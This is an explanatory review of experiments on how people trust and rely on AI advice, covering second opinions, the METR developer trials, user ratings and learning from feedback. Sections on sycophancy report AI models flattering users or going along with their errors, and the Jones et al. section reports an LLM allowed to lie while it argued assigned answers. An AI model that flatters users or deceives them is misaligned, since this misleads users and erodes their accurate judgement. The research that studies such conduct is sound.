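In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) controlled when people saw a second opinion. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative after receiving an AI's recommendation, and some also saw a second opinion on every review. Those who saw the second opinions followed the AI less when it was wrong, but also less when it was right, and their accuracy did not change reliably. Both decreases were larger when the second opinion disagreed with the AI more often. The results were similar whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to another person or another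 AI.

Many of the disagreements occurred when the AI was right, so they gave people a reason to reject good advice as well as bad. In a third experiment, participants could choose when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong advice than comparable people who had no second opinions, without rejecting more correct advice. This benefit appeared only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. If people can sense which recommendations are doubtful, asking only about those should avoid some misleading disagreements.

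### Agreement that carries no information

In ordinary use, AIs that agree are right more often than AIs that disagree, so it is hard to tell whether people respond to the agreement itself or to something else about the case. Mishra and colleagues separated the two in an experiment on used-car prices. GPT-5.1 judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high three times, once from the car's photographs, once from its specifications, and once from both. All participants saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the other two.

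The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the advice any more likely to be right.

| | Combined verdict only | Separate verdicts also shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate verdicts agreed** | | |
| Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Separate verdicts disagreed** | | |
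| Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Visible agreement made people follow the advice more often, even when it was wrong. Their decisions about these cars still became slightly more accurate, rising from 62.5% to 66.3%, because the AI was right three times out of four. With the same changes in behaviour, showing the agreement would have lowered accuracy for any AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. (The figures for wrong advice come from only eight cars in each group, so they may depend on those particular cars.)

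Participants did not use visible disagreement. Mishra and colleagues had expected it to warn them, but the display did not explain what a disagreement meant, and participants never learned whether their decisions were right. The researchers also did not record whether people looked at the separate verdicts on each car. Ignoring the disagreements did no harm in this experiment because they were no more informative than the agreements.

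The separate verdicts also came from the same model, which could misjudge a car's value in the same way from the photographs and the specifications. Similarly, a doctor who asks one tool about a patient's symptoms and then about the patient's blood tests may get matching answers because the tool makes the same mistake twice. Telling the doctor that the answers share a source might not stop her from counting them as independent support. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people treated agreement between dependent sources this way, even after being told that only independent support should count.

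An answer's internal consistency can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues had found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but none of the right answers in that study contained contradictions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) reused the questions and the fictional AI, Theta, but wrote consistent and contradictory versions of both right and wrong answers. One contradictory version said that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the government had banned diving there, then that licensed companies ran trips.

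Each of the 604 participants answered eight questions and saw all four kinds of response twice.

| | Consistent response | Contradictory response |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Answered correctly | 45.1% | 44.9% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.24 | 4.68 |
| Wrote a follow-up question | 22.0% | 43.4% |
| Time per question | 57 seconds | 77 seconds |

Contradictions made participants more careful, but accuracy hardly changed because they turned away from right answers about as much as from wrong ones. They asked more questions and took more time, but they could not tell which half of a contradictory response was true because they had no way to look anything up. Noticing a contradiction could be more useful outside the experiment, where users can check a source and where contradictions may be more common in wrong answers, as they were in Kim and colleagues' set.

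The experiment mainly tested whether descriptions of LLMs affect how people use them. Before the questions, most participants watched a short video that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. Overall agreement with Theta was between 74% and 77% in every group, including people who saw no video. But those who watched the machine video agreed less with contradictory responses (57%), so the video may have made them more alert to contradictions.

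### When an AI agrees with the user

All these experiments concern agreement among AI outputs. The best evidence on what happens when an AI also agrees with the user's initial judgement comes from a quiz tournament. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recruited 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and chose two AIs per game from a pool of 16. The players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

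The teams used the AIs well. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, while an AI chosen at random from those they used was right 59.4% of the time. When the team was wrong and an AI had the right answer, the team failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time (about 39 decisions), which is the study's rate of under-reliance. When the team was right at first, it switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time (about 11 decisions), which is the study's rate of overreliance.

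Under-reliance was therefore the more common error, but the two rates are not quite comparable. The 1.7% is a share of 666 decisions, and in at least 359 of those both AIs gave the team's own right answer, so there was no wrong advice to follow. In the 62 decisions where neither AI supported the team's right answer, the team gave it up 12.9% of the time. (The published breakdown covers 1,664 decisions, although the paper reports 1,440 in total, so all these counts are approximate.)

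Gor and colleagues' breakdown shows no overreliance when the two AIs agreed with each other, which contradicts their statement that overreliance exceeded 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. The 12.9% overreliance comes entirely from questions on which the AIs also disagreed with each other. The study is therefore poor evidence about whether experts abandon a right answer when two AIs give the same wrong one.

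The researchers also watched recordings of the games to find out why teams changed their answers. They analysed 682 revisions in which the team had a real choice and at least one human or AI had the right answer. In 375 of these, the team adopted an answer that both AIs shared. It was right every time, partly because the selection left out questions that the team and both AIs all got wrong. In the other 307, teams mostly used their own knowledge to choose, and those choices were right 90.9% of the time. The few choices based on the AIs' confidence scores were right only 54.5% of the time.

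In 31 decisions, the team's first answer was wrong, one AI agreed with it, and the other AI gave the right answer. Teams failed to adopt the right answer in 20 of these decisions (64.5%), and these failures account for roughly half of all the under-reliance in the study. Teams that had been confident in their first answer kept it in 81% of cases, compared with 30% for teams that had been unsure, though the unsure group includes only ten decisions.

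Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. That may be part of the explanation, but keeping an answer that one AI supported was a good policy in this tournament. The breakdown implies at least 183 decisions in which the team and one AI were right and the other AI was wrong, compared with 31 in which only the other AI was right. The supported answer was therefore correct about six times out of seven. Teams also rarely gave up a right answer that an AI had confirmed. Their 64.5% failure rate in those 31 decisions is what one would expect from people who usually follow a sensible rule and cannot tell when it fails. Questions that mislead both a team and an AI probably also have tempting wrong answers, so some teams might have kept theirs without any AI support.

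A user may give up a right answer when AIs agree with each other against her, or keep a wrong one when an AI agrees with her and she sees no reason to check it. Suppose the family doctor asks two tools about her tired and breathless patient, and one suggests asthma while the other suggests anaemia. She already suspected asthma, so two of the three opinions now seem to support it. But if she typed her suspicion into the first tool along with the symptoms, its answer may partly repeat her own, in which case asthma has less independent support than it seems to.

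Experiments with a single AI can easily miss the second kind of mistake, because RAIR and RSR leave out answers that the AI confirmed. Gor and colleagues could count such mistakes because a second AI had given the right answer.

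## Does advice that seems useful help in fact?

People who use an AI tool every day seldom learn how often it was right, but they can usually say whether they find it useful. Researchers measure how useful people find a tool with a short questionnaire. Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, surveyed staff at a German research organisation who were trying out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. They adapted five statements about usefulness from Davis's questionnaire and a later extension of it. Staff rated each on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−3) to "strongly agree" (+3).

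Scientists' average score rose from 0.42 in late 2024 to 1.09 in spring 2025. They may have learned to use Copilot better, but Microsoft also updated it eight times during the study, and mostly different people answered the two surveys. Answers to the five statements were almost perfectly correlated, so the statements clearly measure a single attitude, but this is no evidence that the attitude is accurate. Schmidt and colleagues warn that the ratings do not measure Copilot's effects objectively. Staff disagreed strongly with a statement about harm from incorrect output, but they could report only harm they had noticed.

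Perceived usefulness predicts adoption because people use a tool when they expect it to help, even if that expectation is mistaken. Some of the correlation may also arise because frequent users get better at using a tool and so find it more useful. When researchers ask the same people about both their opinion of a tool and their use of it, a wish to seem consistent can strengthen the correlation.

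### Useful, correct, fast and good

An AI tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

| Measure | How to find out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | Ask the user | Errors the user never noticed |
| Correctness | Compare the advice with a known right answer | Whether the user needed the answer |
| Time saved | Assign tasks at random to be done with or without AI | Checks that the user skipped |
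| Quality of the final work | Have someone grade it without knowing whether AI helped | How long the work took |

Suppose a doctor needs 20 minutes to write a referral letter by hand. An AI tool drafts it in one minute but gets a drug dose wrong. She spends four minutes reading the draft and two correcting the dose, so the draft saves her 13 minutes despite the error. If she misses the error, she saves 15 minutes, and the tool seems even more useful. A correct answer can also be useless. A tool that tells her anaemia causes tiredness adds nothing to what she knows, and a developer can receive correct code for a feature that no customer wants.

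### A trial of experienced developers

The clearest test of whether people can judge how much time AI saves them is a randomised trial of 16 developers by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Each developer worked on an open-source project, whose code anyone can read, and had contributed to it for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions.

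The developers listed real tasks from their projects, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models in the first half of 2025. The developers recorded their screens, reported their hours and submitted the finished work for review as usual. METR paid them $150 an hour.

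They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The last column of the table applies each percentage to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 80 |
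| Measured | +19% | 119 |

The developers took longer when they used AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them faster. The confidence interval for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%, so the trial is better evidence that AI slowed these developers down than it is of the size of the slowdown.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the time those tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). So they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI changed the time a task took. One likely reason is that developers don't do the same task twice, so someone who fixes a bug in two hours with AI can only imagine how long it would have taken without it.

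In screen recordings of 74 tasks, when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The AI was often unreliable, struggled with such large projects and lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors share. The developers also knew the code so well that AI had less to add. The fifth explanation is that they were too optimistic about AI and kept using it when it slowed them down, although they were free to stop. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster, but the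 evidence on this was unclear. The extra time does not seem to have gone into better work, because the quality of the pull requests was similar with and without AI.

Even the older tools did not slow developers down in every study. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. AI may help more with a set task than with a bug in a project that the developer has maintained for years.

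### Why METR could not repeat the measurement

The 19% slowdown was measured in 16 developers using the tools of early 2025, so it does not estimate the effect of AI on developers now. METR tried to update it with a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

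METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also deterred people.

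Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts three of them to one hour each but makes no difference to the other seven. AI then reduces the total from 100 hours to 73. But if the developer leaves those three tasks out of the experiment, the results will show no effect.

The time spent on each task had also become harder to measure, because some developers ran a coding agent on one task while they worked on another. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

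METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, mainly because participants described larger benefits and because the people and tasks missing from the data were probably those with the most to gain, which would make the estimates too low. This argument relies partly on developers' beliefs, which had been wrong the year before. But if AI were really slowing developers down, someone who expected it to cut 20 hours of work to two would be much further off than someone who expected to save a fifth of their time. The measured times for returning developers also pointed to a larger benefit than the year before. METR still calls its data very weak evidence of how large the increase is.

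### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about the value of respondents' work, such as how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

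Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI:

speed = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9

That week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks by hand. But the person would probably never have built the website by hand, and if the website is not worth much, that week produced hardly more value than a week did before.

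Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they had at around that time, but their measured times showed that they were slower with AI. The groups and questions differ, so this does not prove the survey wrong, but it is a reason not to take the answers at face value.

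METR found other reasons to be cautious about the reported gains. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR still regards the median answers as plausible, but they are better evidence of what technical workers believe than of how much more they produce.

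### Using a tool without trusting its accuracy

Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reported that 84% of developers used or planned to use AI tools, up from 76% in 2024. Over the same year, the share who distrusted the accuracy of AI output rose from 31% to 46%. (Stack Overflow runs a website where programmers answer one another's questions.)

According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who used AI coding assistants or agents did so daily. Among all respondents, 62% viewed AI tools favourably, compared with 71% of daily users.

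Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked how much people trusted AI output at work and let them attach conditions to the answer.

| Answer | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

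Stack Overflow adds up four of these answers to conclude that 87% had some trust in AI output, compared with 31% in 2025. The comparison is misleading because the answer options changed. A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could choose "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind.

That answer also explains why it can be sensible to use a tool that is often wrong. Let T be the time a job takes by hand, c the time needed to get and check the AI's attempt, and p the chance that the attempt is right. If the developer tries AI first and does the job by hand whenever the attempt fails, the average time is

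c + (1 − p) × T

Suppose a developer tries AI first and does the job by hand if the AI's attempt is wrong. This saves time on average if getting and checking the attempt takes less time than the chance that it is right multiplied by the time the job takes without AI. For a 30-minute job and an AI that is right 40% of the time, the limit is 12 minutes. If getting and checking the attempt takes three minutes, the job takes 21 minutes on average, a saving of nine. If it takes 20 minutes, the average is 38 minutes, and the developer would be better off without AI.

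Developers seem to use AI most where they can check its output. In the 2026 survey, 67% of those who developed with AI used it to write code in areas they knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. But the formula is accurate only if checking catches every error. The developer at the online shop tested his function with two ordinary names, so he would have counted the flawed code as time saved.

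### What clinicians' ratings can establish

Providers of clinical AI tools often have plenty of data on use and satisfaction before anybody has checked the answers. Tytler (2025), in *Adoption, usability and perceived clinical value*, evaluated iatroX, a tool that answers clinical questions from UK guidelines. Users asked it about 40,000 questions in 16 weeks. A random tenth of web sessions displayed one-question surveys, which gave these results:

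| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | "Yes" with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is iatroX useful? | 50 | 2 | 6 | 86% (75–93%) |
| Is its information accurate? | 30 | 1 | 9 | 75% (60–86%) |
| Did it save you time today? | 14 | 3 | 6 | 61% (41–78%) |
| Would you use it again? | 14 | 0 | 1 | 93% (70–99%) |

These answers are reasonable evidence that most respondents liked iatroX and expected to return. They are weaker evidence about clinicians in general, because the users had chosen the tool themselves and the survey was anonymous, so nobody knows how many were doctors. Tytler founded iatroX and owns part of the company. The evaluation collected 1,223 responses, but the eight questions with published results account for only 315 of them.

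The 75% in the second row is a share of people, not the share of iatroX's answers that were accurate. People often consult a reference tool because they do not know the answer, so the nine who replied "don't know" may have been the most realistic. Each question went to a different set of sessions, so it is impossible to tell how many users found iatroX useful but inaccurate.

Tytler acknowledges that the study did not compare the answers with an independent standard. Clinicians could provide one by grading a random sample of answers without seeing users' ratings. Suppose they found 90 of 100 answers right, and users had called 80% of both the right and the wrong answers accurate. The overall rating of 80% would look respectable, but it would not help anyone find the ten wrong answers. If users had instead called only 20% of the wrong answers accurate, a low rating would be a useful warning.

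### Are agreeable answers rated as better?

A user may also rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effects of sycophancy in three experiments on personal conflicts. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Participants received answers that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour.

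Participants rated the endorsing answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the endorsing AI more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Afterwards, they were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. The comparison was with an AI that disapproved, so the higher ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. The study had no neutral condition because participants tended to take neutral answers as approval.

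People can notice a problem with a sycophantic AI and still follow it. In one experiment, warning labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026).

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, another to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on general knowledge. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions, 45% for the mildly sycophantic version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

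Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. They gave the accuracy-first version an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model, and trusted it less. Another 198 people used the versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ reliably between versions. The participants never saw the questions from the accuracy test, so these results do not show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions changed the AI's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so a politer accuracy-first version might have done better.

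Naveed and Fain found no reliable difference in ratings between the ordinary model, which already agreed with users often, and the two sycophantic versions. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people responses to workplace and personal conflicts. The responses ranged from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence rose with agreeableness up to a point, then fell when the praise became excessive. Users may therefore find it harder to recognize flattery in a moderately agreeable answer than in an extravagant one.

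*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured whether agreeable advice helped people solve a problem with a checkable result, which none of these earlier experiments did. In the study, 24 students new to machine learning had to repair two faulty programs that train a model to make predictions, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot went along with the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them.

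| | Agreeable chatbot | Corrective chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 5% | 49% |
| Share of working time spent overrelying on the chatbot | 47% | 3% |

Yet the students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not clearly differ, and 17 of the 24 did not notice that one was more agreeable. Some thought the agreeable chatbot had helped them less because they had asked poor questions. The students sensed that their program had improved more with the corrective chatbot, but this did not clearly raise their opinion of it.

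The study had only 24 students, so it could have missed a modest difference in ratings. Its two chatbots also probably differed more than ordinary chatbots would. A separate AI, which had the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, and Bo and colleagues told one chatbot to be sycophantic.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how agreeable answers can feel productive even to someone who reasons well. The problem arises when an AI chooses examples to fit the user's theory and the user treats them as a fair sample of the facts. Suppose a user is trying to work out whether a hidden rule allows only even numbers or all whole numbers, and thinks both equally likely. If examples came at random from the numbers the rule allows, an even number would be certain under the first theory and have a 50% chance under the second.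 Five even numbers in a row would then favour "only even numbers" by

1⁵ / 0.5⁵ = 32 to 1

or about 97%. But if the user has mentioned the first theory and the AI picks even numbers to match it, the five examples are no evidence for it at all. The user should still be at 50%.

The same thing can happen when the family doctor asks an AI tool which details of her patient's history point to asthma. All five details it lists may be true, and she may find the answer very useful. But if the tool would have listed five details pointing to anaemia just as readily, she has learned almost nothing about which condition the patient has.

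## Do people learn from experience when to trust an AI?

Users can learn from experience how far to rely on an AI only if they find out whether its advice was right. They need to find out while they still remember the advice, and often enough to distinguish an unreliable tool from bad luck. They also need to be able to connect the result to the advice. The developer at the online shop and the family doctor can't count on such feedback, because flawed code can run normally and iron tablets can bring a temporary improvement.

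Even with quick, clear feedback, people need many answers to judge how reliable a tool is. The chance of at most one mistake in ten answers is 74% for a tool that is right 90% of the time and 38% for one that is right 80% of the time, so ten answers are weak evidence of which tool someone is using. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) add in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that feedback on ordinary advice often comes late, depends on many things besides the advice, or never comes at all.

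### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known findings about how people respond to algorithms seem to conflict. In the first, from *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts from data, such as how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes. Before the main task, participants saw how accurate the model's forecasts had been, how accurate their own had been, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, which in four of the five studies meant their own.

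The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the task about students, and 90% to 97% more in a task about air travel. Yet people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. Of those who saw both their own results and the model's, 83% had seen the model do better, and they too were less likely to choose it. In the first study, seeing the model's results lowered people's average confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 out of 5. Seeing their own worse results did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves.

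Some of this caution was reasonable. The model's estimates of the students' positions were off by about 23 percentiles on average, so someone who had seen only those errors might have hoped to do better. People who had seen both sets of results did not have this reason. They should have asked whether the model made fewer mistakes than they did, but they seem to have asked only whether it made any.

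The second finding, from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), is that people relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. They moved 45% of the way towards the estimate if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. Results were similar when participants forecast how popular songs would become and how attractive one person would find another.

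The studies differ in ways that can explain the conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and people in the earlier studies who had seen no results also chose the model more often than the human. The alternative to the algorithm also matters. Logg and colleagues compared it with advice from other people, whereas most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to give up their own forecasts, and people tend to give their own judgement too much weight whoever the adviser is. The preference for the algorithm weakened when Logg and colleagues had participants choose between its estimate and their own. Having some control may also help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people would use imperfect algorithms if they could modify them even slightly.

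Experience in the subject did not help people use the advice better. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

### An assistant that was always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn about an LLM's accuracy by talking to it. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, and answered each again. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

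The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question, depending on its record on the first four.

| Experiment | Told the right answers? | Participant's first answer to the fifth question | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Sure and right | 67% | – | 21% |
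| 3 | No | Sure and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, LLM | Yes | Sure, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | Sure, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had been right every time; the difference between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could be due to chance. With feedback, the assistant's record mattered a great deal. But in the first experiment, 61% of participants still switched to the assistant's answer after seeing it make four errors in a row. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because they were so unsure of their first answers. Even so, someone who had concluded that the assistant was always wrong should never have switched, because with only two options, its disagreement would have meant that the participant was right.

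The third experiment gives the clearest evidence, because the researchers assigned feedback at random and the assistant's last piece of advice was always false. Every participant had started with the right answer, so the share who kept it is the RSR for that decision. Without feedback, the RSR was 0.62 after a good record and 0.52 after a bad one. With feedback, it was 0.33 after a good record and 0.79 after a bad one. Feedback therefore made people more likely to keep the right answer when the assistant had been wrong before, but less likely to keep it when the assistant had been right.

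The choice of questions helps to explain why participants learned so little without feedback. The researchers chose the first four so that each participant had been confidently right about two and confidently wrong about two. The always-right assistant agreed with the right answers and disputed the wrong ones, while the always-wrong assistant did the reverse. Both therefore agreed twice and disagreed twice, so participants could tell them apart only by the quality of their arguments. A specialist who is usually right when she feels sure would also notice a bad assistant repeatedly contradicting things she knows, so the result applies better to people asking about unfamiliar subjects.

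Participants did notice some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, they got no feedback. When the assistant disagreed with them in these conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. When it only stated an answer, without a conversation, it persuaded them 25% of the time if it was right and 32% if it was wrong. Conversation made the assistant more persuasive overall, but it also gave people a chance to find the weaknesses in a false claim.

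Participants had to be fairly sure of their own answer to use that chance. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that being right made the LLM about 17 percentage points more persuasive when participants were 90% sure, but only about one point more persuasive when they were 50% sure. Confidence was a poor guide, though, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

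Noticing a bad argument did not make people warier of the assistant later. In the second experiment, participants rated how often the assistant was wrong on a seven-point scale. They gave the always-right assistant 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, yet both were equally persuasive on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

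The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The first time an adviser disagreed with a participant, GPT-5 was persuasive 83% of the time and the humans 50%. GPT-5's rate was 90% after four right answers, an increase that could be due to chance, but 55% after a mixed record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in LLMs and lose it when they learn of errors, which fits the older findings on algorithms. Human advisers gained little from a good record, perhaps because they often explained right answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the right answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

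These experiments probably show stronger persuasion than most people encounter in ordinary use. The researchers told the LLM to argue for its assigned answer and allowed it to lie, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. All five conversations also took place in one sitting. But an ordinary tool that is wrong one time in ten would give its users far fewer clues that it can be wrong than one that is wrong every time.

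### When the only feedback is what happens to the patient

Jones and colleagues told participants the right answer. Doctors more often see only whether a patient got better, which is much harder to learn from. Vinas, Blanco and Matute studied learning from patient outcomes in two experiments with 223 people who said they were doctors (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026).

Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and found out at once whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. It was fairly effective in the first experiment and had no effect in the second. Afterwards, the doctors rated how effective the drug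 was for each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctors' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

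The doctors followed the labels in both experiments and came to believe that the drug worked better in the "high" group. In the second experiment, they also believed that a drug with no effect worked. An earlier study by the same researchers had found the same pattern in the general public.

The doctors' decisions made the false labels look accurate. At the average rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 patients in the "high" group would recover, compared with 14 of 30 in the "low" group, only because fewer patients in the "low" group got the drug. A doctor who compared the two totals would have thought the AI was right. To discover the error, she had to compare the groups separately for treated and untreated patients.

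Following the labels also left doctors with little to compare. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three "high" patients untreated, too few to judge how many would have recovered anyway. But this can't fully explain the ratings, because doctors in the second experiment left about 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated and saw about 13 of those recover, yet still gave the drug a rating of 47 for that group. They may have paid attention mainly to recoveries among treated patients. This would fit the ratings for the "high" group, which were close to 70 in both experiments, but not the lower ratings for the "low" group.

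Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible at first. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients and had no reason to think that the AI was experimental. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify the doctors' decisions better than their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments had no group without labels or with labels from a human expert, so they do not show that an AI's label misleads doctors more than anyone else's would. In practice, doctors also know more about their patients and can discuss surprising results with colleagues.

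The doctors in the first experiment rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average, after 60 patients whose results contradicted it. Doctors who gave higher ratings were not clearly more likely to follow the AI's labels.

People may learn to make the same mistakes as an AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images by whether they contained more dark or light cells, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one kind of image. Those not warned about errors misclassified such images 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people working without AI. In a second phase, they still misclassified 24% of them, compared with 6%.

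### Trust after real use

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The students filled in a questionnaire before and after a lecture on Copilot, and again after a ten-day project in which they used it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

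| Students who said their trust had... | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49% | 39% |
| Stayed the same | 34% | 24% |
| Decreased | 17% | 37% |

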